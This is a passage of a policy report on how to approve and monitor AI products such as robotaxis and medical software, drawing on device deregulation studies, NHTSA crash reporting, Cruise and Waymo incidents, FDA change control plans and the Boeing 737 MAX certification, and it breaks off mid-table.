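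Following patients delays a device's release but can reveal that the device is dangerous, whereas working out which tests the regulator wants delays good and bad devices equally and reveals nothing about either.

### Moving devices to lighter rules

The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower risk class while similar types stay where they are. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the two groups before and after these moves. It covers 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I, where makers generally need no review.

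| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | More than doubled | Up 62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600%, from one every ten years per device type | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change; hospital stays may have risen | Hospital stays down 61–71%; deaths probably down |

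The percentages look large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. The estimated fall in prices is also less certain than it looks. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, and when human coders did the matching, the fall was less than half as large.

Rogers thinks the threat of lawsuits explains the surprising fall in injuries. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected the makers of many Class II devices from injury claims. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost this protection and faced greater liability if somebody got hurt. Safety improved most among large companies, which can't escape a big verdict by going bankrupt. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no legal protection left to lose, and the devices' safety didn't change.

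That is much better evidence for liability than the studies of small aircraft and consumer goods. But it applies to devices the FDA had already judged low-risk for their class, so injuries might not have fallen if the agency had deregulated devices at random. Adverse-event reports are also erratic. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, described the safety results for the move from Class III to Class II as "Mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

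Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II made it less safe if its type had been around for less than about 30 years. For moves to Class I, the figure was about 63 years. Lighter rules still brought more innovation in these newer types. He suggests that manufacturers and regulators need those years to discover how a device fails.

### What carries over to AI

None of these medical device studies was about AI, and an implant is much harder to withdraw than a robotaxi fleet. Implants belong in the last column of the invented example, where waiting is the better choice, and the European record is consistent with that. Early release is less risky for a robotaxi service, provided somebody notices any problem.

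European doctors could wait for trial results before using a device, but a passenger who orders a robotaxi or a patient who asks a chatbot about a headache is unlikely to look for a trial. Early approval of AI could therefore bring both benefits and harms to the public faster than early approval of implants did.

Rogers's results support lighter rules for old and well-understood devices, and very little AI is either. Viz.ai's stroke program, the first of its kind, dates from 2018. Age is only a proxy for experience, though, and a fleet of self-driving cars that covers millions of miles a week may reveal its faults much faster than a contact lens did. That experience is less useful if each new model fails in new ways. Thirty years is not a sensible waiting period for software, but Rogers's results are a reason not to deregulate a two-year-old chatbot.

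Lawsuits may also fail to keep new products safe if the companies selling them have little to lose in court. In Rogers's data, lighter rules attracted mostly small and inexperienced companies, which have the least to lose. He therefore suggests requiring such companies to carry liability insurance.

Stern's finding probably carries over best, because confusion about procedure doesn't depend on the technology. Regulators could shorten the wait without accepting less evidence by finishing aviation's standard for neural networks and specifying how much evidence a generative medical device needs.

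## Does monitoring after release find failures in time?

A monitored release can save more lives than a year of testing, but only if the monitoring is likely enough to catch a harmful system. Nobody has measured that likelihood for driverless cars or medical software. It depends on whether people report failures, whether the regulator knows how much the product is used, how many reports it takes before someone acts, and whether they have the power to stop the product.

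### How long the first report takes

Suppose a failure happens *r* times per mile, a fleet drives *m* miles a week, and people report a share *s* of the failures. The average wait for the first report, in weeks, is

1 / (*r* × *m* × *s*).

If the failure happens once in 10 million miles and the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, the first report arrives after 5 weeks on average when people report every case, and after 50 weeks when they report one in ten. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, there is about a 5% chance that the wait is more than three times the average, which is 15 weeks with full reporting and nearly three years with one in ten.

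If people report a share *s* of failures, an average of 1 / *s* failures happen up to and including the first one reported. That is one failure with full reporting and ten if people report one in ten. The average is the same for a fleet of any size, but a larger fleet reaches that number sooner. It also has more failures while engineers work on a repair.

A single report may be enough if the failure is unmistakable, but many faults only make existing problems, such as crashes, more frequent. Suppose a fleet normally has four injury crashes a week and a software update raises that to five. After 16 weeks, it will have had about 80 crashes instead of 64. Chance typically moves such a total up or down by about eight, so an excess of 16 is only just noticeable. If the update had doubled the rate, a week or two would have been enough. A regulator can act on smaller differences, but will then investigate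 more updates that have no fault.

The regulator also has to know the mileage, because a fleet that drives 25% more will have 80 crashes instead of 64 even if the system has developed no new fault.

### What American companies have to report

NHTSA gets much of its information about these crashes through its Standing General Order, which it first issued in June 2021. The order applies to companies it names, 106 of them in May 2026. They must report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system or with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025:

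| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the middle of the next month | No report |
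| Less damage, where the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the middle of the next month | No report |

This version is looser than the previous one, which required companies to report the worst crashes within one day, to report crashes involving Level 2 systems in which a vehicle was towed, and to file every month even if nothing had happened. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

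The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged and asked the Office of Management and Budget to let it keep collecting the reports for three more years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) mentions a plan to turn the order into a regulation. The agency expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance.

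NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports. It explained that the order is meant to give early warning of individual crashes worth investigating, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation. This works when a car does something plainly wrong, but an update that raises crashes from four a week to five would give NHTSA no reason to open an investigation and ask for mileage.

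Companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. A robotaxi sends its operator a stream of data, but many privately owned cars do not. Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up the collection to detect crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month from federal investigators. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA answered that its definition of "notice" already covers information from any source, and left it unchanged. This does not solve the problem, because a company can still avoid notice by not looking for crashes.

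Uneven reporting can also make a safer car look more dangerous than a less safe one. Suppose one model has 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles and its maker learns of 95% of them, while another has 20 and its maker learns of 30%. The public data will show about 9.5 for the safer model and 6 for the more dangerous one. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns about this. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of their crash accounts confidential, and those accounts are often what outside researchers most need.

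The order's largest gap is that it covers only crashes. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing but touches nobody, its operator does not have to report it under the order. NHTSA considered collecting reports of near misses in 2026 but decided that this would burden companies too much. It relies on complaints and press reports instead.

### Cruise's incomplete account

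On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had the whole event on video. Its staff met with California's DMV and other agencies the next day, and the DMV later complained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the full video without describing it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

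The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

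Regulators heard about the crash within a day, which counts as perfect reporting under the formula. But they could not judge the danger, because Cruise had not told them that the car drove on with the pedestrian underneath. That is a much more serious problem than a car being unable to avoid a person thrown in front of it. A longer deadline would not have helped, because Cruise already knew what had happened.

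The DMV found out after 11 days because more than one agency had dealt with the company and a recording existed. Regulators could rely less on such luck by requiring companies to send the raw video of every serious crash. NHTSA rejected independent verification of reports in 2026 because it would slow reporting. That is a fair objection to an audit, but sending a video file should add little delay.

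The fines were trivial for General Motors, which had spent billions of dollars on Cruise. Losing the permits mattered more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

The fault described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows how an update can make a sensible feature dangerous. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses. On 20 August 2025 it released a version that predicted the intentions of other road users differently. With that version, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

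The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring found a case on 22 September. The press reported an incident that happened in Atlanta the same day, which led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Cameras on school buses in Austin also recorded violations. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

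Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district disagreed. It had counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about the software on 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that officials knew of at least three violations after 17 November, when every car had the update. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board had opened its own investigation.

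The district had the best evidence but the least power to act on it. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). The district was still making the request in January.

NHTSA opened a formal query into the repair on 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update therefore did not fix the problem completely, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months. If the update had cut the rate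 by 80%, ten school months with it would still have produced as many violations as those two months without it, and more if Waymo's cars were also driving further. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

There may also have been more than one fault. Waymo blamed a version released in August 2025, but Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May. If some of those happened before the August release, the repair would not have addressed their cause.

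### Waymo and the construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the cases the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the service learned of and responded to closures.

That first repair lasted less than a month. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. By 29 June, every driverless car had new software meant to recognise construction zones better and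 slow down in them. In November, after more cars drove into a closure on Highway 101, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways.

Waymo noticed the problem more easily than it fixed it. Its committee met within a day or so of each group of incidents, and because the company owns every car, it could install new software across the fleet in under two weeks. But the April repair addressed the way those six cars had entered a closure, and the Bay Area cars entered one in a different way.

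Showing that a repair works takes much longer than installing it. If a fleet had been failing about once a week, three weeks without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate had fallen. To be 95% confident that it had fallen by at least 90%, Waymo would need 30 weeks without a failure at the same mileage. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the new software. Simulation and track tests can partly justify returning that soon, but they depend on engineers having thought of the other ways a car could enter a closed lane.

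A regulator could treat a repair like a new product and let the cars back in steps, starting, for example, with freeways that have no planned roadworks. It could also agree in advance on how many further incidents would end the permission. NHTSA had no such threshold for the school bus violations, which is one reason they could continue for so long before it formally questioned the repair.

### Recalls of medical AI

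Medical software is harder to monitor because its failures are seldom obvious. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation had more recalls.

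Early recalls could mean that monitoring works quickly or that the FDA lets weak products through. The researchers favour the second explanation, and the link between early recalls and missing validation supports it. The 890 devices without a recall are not necessarily safe, because some may have faults that nobody has looked for. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch too early, as the researchers suggest, or more hospitals may use their products and so find more faults. The data cannot show which explanation is right because nobody publishes how often hospitals use each device.

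The FDA's database of adverse events, MAUDE, should reveal problems before a recall. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five of the devices, and nearly all the other devices had no reports.

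Even when a problem is reported, the report often doesn't show whether AI contributed to it. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports on devices that contained AI. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 25% of them. Another 35% did not contain enough information to tell.

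MAUDE's categories suit a pump that stops or a battery that catches fire. When software misses a tumour, the radiologist sees no warning, just as with a healthy patient's scan. The cancer may turn up a year later at another hospital, where no one knows that software read the earlier image. Suppose that in every 1,000 scans, a program misses one cancer that a radiologist alone would have found. If hospitals use it on a million scans a year, 1,000 cancers would go undetected annually. If nobody connects any of them to the program, the share reported is zero, and the formula gives an infinite wait.

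Better reporting forms could help only with mistakes that users notice. Medical Device Network (2025) describes a proposal to build a feedback function into the software so that doctors can report an error as soon as they see it. Finding missed diagnoses requires linking the program's outputs to what later happened to the patients. The Swedish breast screening trial found its interval cancers this way, and university researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis alert by comparing its scores with hospital records. In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in routine use, but it has not yet made such measurement a general requirement.

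### When a good warning looks wrong

A hospital that tracks outcomes can still misinterpret them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless someone intervenes, and a program flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. If doctors ignore the program, 40% of its warnings will prove correct, and it will have identified 80% of the sepsis cases.

Now suppose that doctors act on every warning and prevent half of the 40 cases. Only 20 of the 100 flagged patients develop sepsis, along with the ten whom the program missed:

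| | Doctors ignore the warnings | Doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 50 | 30 |
| Share of warnings that look right | 40% | 20% |
| Share of cases that the program seems to catch | 80% | 67% |

The program has spared 20 people from sepsis, but it now scores worse on both measures of accuracy. Someone monitoring those figures might switch it off, or the maker might retrain it on the new records, in which many patients with early signs of sepsis stayed well. The retrained program would learn that the signs are less dangerous than they are, and would stop warning about some patients whose sepsis could have been prevented. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*.

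Hospitals can partly correct for the effect of treatment by recording which patients got it and when, but the correction is always imperfect because doctors also treat the sickest patients soonest. A more reliable method is to hide the warnings for a random group of patients and compare the outcomes. This is an ordinary trial while nobody knows whether the program works, but once doctors believe it does, they will reasonably object to hiding a warning about a patient who may die. A health service can avoid some of this conflict by introducing the program in a few hospitals at a time, in random order, and using the hospitals still waiting as the comparison.

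### Early, late or never

Monitoring finds a failure early when the failure is frequent or striking, the product records it, and the company that receives the record controls every copy of the product. An incident on 20 April 2026 met these conditions, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road that it could not cross. This one incident was enough to show Waymo that something was wrong, without a trend or a mileage figure. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its operations the same day.

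Rare failures are discovered late even with perfect reporting, because a fleet has to drive a long way before the first one happens. After a first death, investigators would still have to work out whether it revealed a fault or was the kind of crash any car might have.

A failure can also go unaddressed, even when it is obvious to the people it affects, because no rule requires anyone to count it. San Francisco's fire department was already complaining in 2023 that driverless cars got in its way. In July 2026, NHTSA's head told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Requiring a report each time a driverless car blocked a fire engine would probably have established the pattern years earlier.

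Monitoring may never find failures that resemble ordinary bad luck, such as a cancer that the software overlooked or a program that works slightly less well for one group of patients. A regulator who accepts less evidence before sale for a product that can fail in these ways needs a study of patient outcomes under way from the first day of sale, with funding and data access already arranged.

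## How should a system be approved when it keeps changing?

A regulator approves the version of a product that it has examined, but AI developers keep releasing new versions. Requiring fresh approval for every update leaves people using a product with known faults while the maker waits, but if updates never need approval, the product in use may soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that repeated submissions for approval could delay useful improvements to surgical AI. But updates can also introduce faults. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, came from an update.

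Which problem is worse depends largely on how quickly somebody would notice a bad update. Suppose that a fault in a scan-reading program causes *b* missed tumours a month, and that reviewing the repair takes *T* months. The repair has a probability *q* of being harmful, in which case the program misses a further *h* tumours a month until somebody notices after *D* months. If a review would catch every harmful update, skipping it is better when

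(1 − *q*) × *b* × *T* > *q* × *h* × *D*.

Suppose the fault causes 10 missed tumours a month, review takes five months, and one update in ten is harmful and causes 40 more missed tumours a month. The left side is then 45 and the right side is 4 × *D*, so skipping review is better if someone would notice a harmful update within about 11 months. Missed tumours can easily take longer than that to discover.

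Few regulators require review of every change. In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs a new 510(k) clearance only for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The maker records other changes in its own files. Retraining is hard to classify under this rule because it can alter every weight in a network, and so change the program's output for any image.

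### Approving the changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes to a device together with the device itself. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. In a talk on its guidance, the FDA said that a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no further application, and that the law covers all types of device, not only software. The guidance for AI devices, summarised in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), applies to all three American routes to market.

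A plan has three parts. The example is a hypothetical program that marks nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans of the lungs:

| Part | What the maker sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes it expects to make | Retrain the network on images from new CT scanners, keeping its design and its task the same |
| Modification protocol | How it will gather data, retrain the network, test it and release the update | Use scans from five hospitals, with different patients for training and testing; find at least 90% of nodules on every scanner model, old or new, without more false marks; notify hospitals |
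| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol limits the risks | The program should improve on new scanners but might get worse on old ones, so the maker tests both |

Suppose hospitals start buying a new scanner, and the program finds only 82% of nodules on images from it, compared with 93% on those from older models. The maker retrains the network, which then finds 92% on both. This change is within the plan, so the maker can release it without another application. If the retrained network had found only 88% on images from the older scanners, the maker could not have released the update under the plan, even though the FDA had agreed to that kind of change.

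If the maker also wants the program to identify nodules that are probably cancerous, that is a new use and falls outside the plan, however accurate the program is. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model.

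The FDA has to examine the test closely when it reviews the plan, because it will not review each update before release. If the maker tests the program on only 200 nodules, a measured 92% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the true figure could be below the limit.

The plan also has to prevent a slow decline. If each version only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates could take the program from 93% to 83%. The plan for Fibresolve, a real program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, guards against this. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, and its developers had to confirm that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

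### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Covington dates the first American plans to 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, and Li and colleagues report that Japan began allowing similar plans the same year.

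The researchers call the low number a "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be timing. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the maker must submit the plan with its application to sell the device, so it has to predict its updates before it has many customers. Some makers may also expect to make only changes that don't require a new application.

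Dabek and colleagues also checked what the FDA's databases disclosed about each plan:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Method for making and testing them | 83% |
| How the maker will tell users | 74% |
| Assessment of the effects | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These percentages measure how complete the public information is, which is only weak evidence of a plan's quality. A missing element may be in the full plan that the FDA saw, and a plan with all four may still set an easy test. The gaps still matter to hospitals, which can't judge an update without knowing what test it passed. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on principles for such plans, notes that the FDA recommends publishing the planned changes, the test methods, the required performance and how users will hear about updates.

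Among the plans that specified how the maker would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on revised labelling or instructions. Only 30% relied on writing to users directly, and only a third included a notice on the screen. A radiologist who has used a program for two years is unlikely to reread the manual, and an on-screen notice would be harder to miss.

### Europe, cars and aircraft

Other regulators draw the line in different places:

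| Rules | What needs fresh approval | Learning while in use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, for a device with a plan | Significant changes outside the plan | Only as far as the plan allows |
| EU AI Act | "Substantial" modifications | Allowed within limits that the maker documented beforehand |
| UN Regulation 156, for vehicles | Updates that affect what the authority approved | No separate rule |
| Aviation | Major changes to the design | Excluded from the draft standard for neural networks |

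Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Retraining the lung program for a new scanner would not count as substantial if the maker had documented it in advance, but an unplanned change that made the program judge whether nodules are cancerous would count.

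The exception for planned changes resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the maker must give, so a maker could try to cover almost any change with a vague description. The paper also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in the EU's medical device rules, so a maker may have to assess the same update under both sets of rules and could get different answers. Where the Act lets makers assess their own systems, as it does for software that balances a power grid, a substantial modification only requires the maker to repeat that assessment.

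**UN Regulation 156**, in force since 2021, covers software updates in cars and other vehicles. The approval authority first audits how the carmaker prepares, records and delivers updates, then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must work out whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker may need to have the approval extended. An identification number in the vehicle links its software to the approval, so an inspector can check that the two match. If an update fails during installation, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

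The rule works well for a change to the brakes, because engineers can measure whether the stopping distance is still within the limit. It is harder to apply to automated driving. Waymo's engineers, for example, could easily have missed that their faulty update would affect how the cars behaved around school buses. The identification number would not have helped, since it shows which version a car has but not how well that version drives. American carmakers don't face this question for cars they sell at home, because they certify those cars themselves.

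Aviation authorities prefer a neural network that has stopped learning before approval, so that every aircraft flies with the version covered by the approval evidence. They class later changes as minor or major, and in Europe an approved design company can approve minor ones itself. When ordinary software changes, engineers trace which parts are affected and retest only those. They can't do this after retraining a network, so they may have to retest all of it.

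Freezing a program works fairly well for a runway detector, because runways change little over decades, but less well in a hospital, where scanners, treatments and patients change. Lenz observes that American quality rules require new verification when the maker changes a design, but that a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. A frozen program therefore still needs monitoring, and its maker needs a quick way to repair it.

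### When the supplier changes the model

All these rules assume that the maker decides when its product changes, but a maker that builds a device on another company's general-purpose model may not have that control. For example, the device might send patients' questions to a model running on the supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces that model, the device can behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. Hall Render notes that the underlying model can influence which requests a device refuses and how it formats its answers, and that the maker may know little about how the supplier trained the model.

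In Question 24 of its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a supplier's model that may affect safety or effectiveness, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For changes in general, the FDA is considering options that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation is possible only if the maker can stop the supplier's change from reaching patients.

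The most direct remedy is a contract that keeps the device on one version of the model until the device maker chooses to switch. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate such a contract now. But the supplier will not run an old version forever, and Microsoft warns developers that a host may retire a model for reasons beyond their control. If the supplier gives six months' notice and approval of the replacement takes eight, the maker must either withdraw the device for two months or run it on a model not yet approved for it. A maker can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

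Covington reports that the FDA asks about the contracts and technical controls device makers use to detect and respond to a supplier's updates. Notice of an update gives the maker time to test it, but a small device company may have little power to demand notice from a large AI developer. The maker also can't learn from the notice alone whether the new model is worse for diabetes patients, because the supplier may never have tested that.

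After a device changes, the maker can repeat the benchmarks the device passed before approval and compare the results. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether nightly tests of this kind would be enough to catch unexpected changes to a supplier's model. Suppose the hypothetical diabetes chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month, and a new model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100. A test that night would limit the number of dangerous conversations to about 17, while with monthly tests there could be 500.

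Detecting smaller changes requires a much larger test. If the rate of dangerous advice doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will find two dangerous answers on average instead of one, which could easily be chance. A test of 20,000 would find about 40 instead of 20, which is a clear warning. Paying doctors to grade 20,000 conversations a night would cost too much, so a second AI model would probably do it. That model needs checking too, especially if it comes from the chatbot's supplier, because an update could change both models in the same direction.

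**A confidential file.** The FDA also proposes a "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which a supplier would give the agency details of its model that it doesn't want to publish. The FDA already keeps such files for other components, so a company that sells plastic for catheters can show the agency its recipe without showing its customers. According to Hall Render, a model's file could include its design, the origin of its training data, its known failures and the supplier's commitments about updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application if the supplier agreed. This would save work when many devices use the same model. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, however, and the maker would still have to show that its device is safe.

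The file would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for the companies that build on them, though this doesn't oblige them to keep an old version running.

A change control plan might be able to cover a supplier's updates. Hogan Lovells reports that in November 2025 the FDA stressed that plans for generative devices should define how far a model's parameters may shift. A device maker can't guarantee such a limit for a model it doesn't control, but it could promise that no new version will reach patients until the whole device has passed a fixed set of tests. The description of modifications would then contain little detail about what the supplier will change, and the plan's safety would depend almost entirely on the tests. That may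 be acceptable for a device with a narrow task, such as turning a doctor's notes into a list of current medicines, where a test can cover most of what the device does. It is much riskier for a chatbot that patients can ask anything.

Fixed versions make the other remedies more useful because the maker can test a new model before patients depend on it. The maker can run the new version in a shadow deployment beside the old one and have clinicians review the cases where the two disagree. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version running during the comparison.

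## Who does the checking, and can they keep up?

Comparing a new model with an old one protects patients only if the people doing it understand the device and are willing to hold back a bad update. For safety-critical products, those people usually belong to one of four groups:

| Checker | Example | What they know | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's staff | FDA reviewers | The law, and how similar products from many companies have failed; about this product, mostly what the maker tells them | Fear of blame; pressure from politicians and industry to hurry |
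| The maker's employees, acting for the regulator | Boeing engineers who approve designs for the FAA | The product in detail, including internal tests and rejected designs | The maker controls their pay and careers |
| A paid outside body | European notified bodies | Many companies' products, but only what they ask to see of each | The maker chooses them, pays them and can go elsewhere |
| The maker alone | American carmakers | Everything the company knows | Sales and deadlines, though fear of recalls and lawsuits works the other way |

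Outside bodies paid to do the checking can miss a great deal. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

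An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors strongly affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of a neural network. But European makers still choose and pay their notified bodies, much as the factories chose and paid their auditors.

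### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of delegating approval to a manufacturer's employees. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because manufacturers have experts that the authorities lack.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written for when it should act, and did not use machine learning. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that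 sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

On 29 October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 it happened four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing another 157 people.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the captain did not record that step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

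Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. It and the inspector general's timeline, which Insurance Journal (2020) describes, show how much the FAA did not know:

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic" | A presentation of 482 slides had two lines on MCAS; investigators found no evidence that Boeing's delegates passed on the simulator result |
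| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training; a delegate agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
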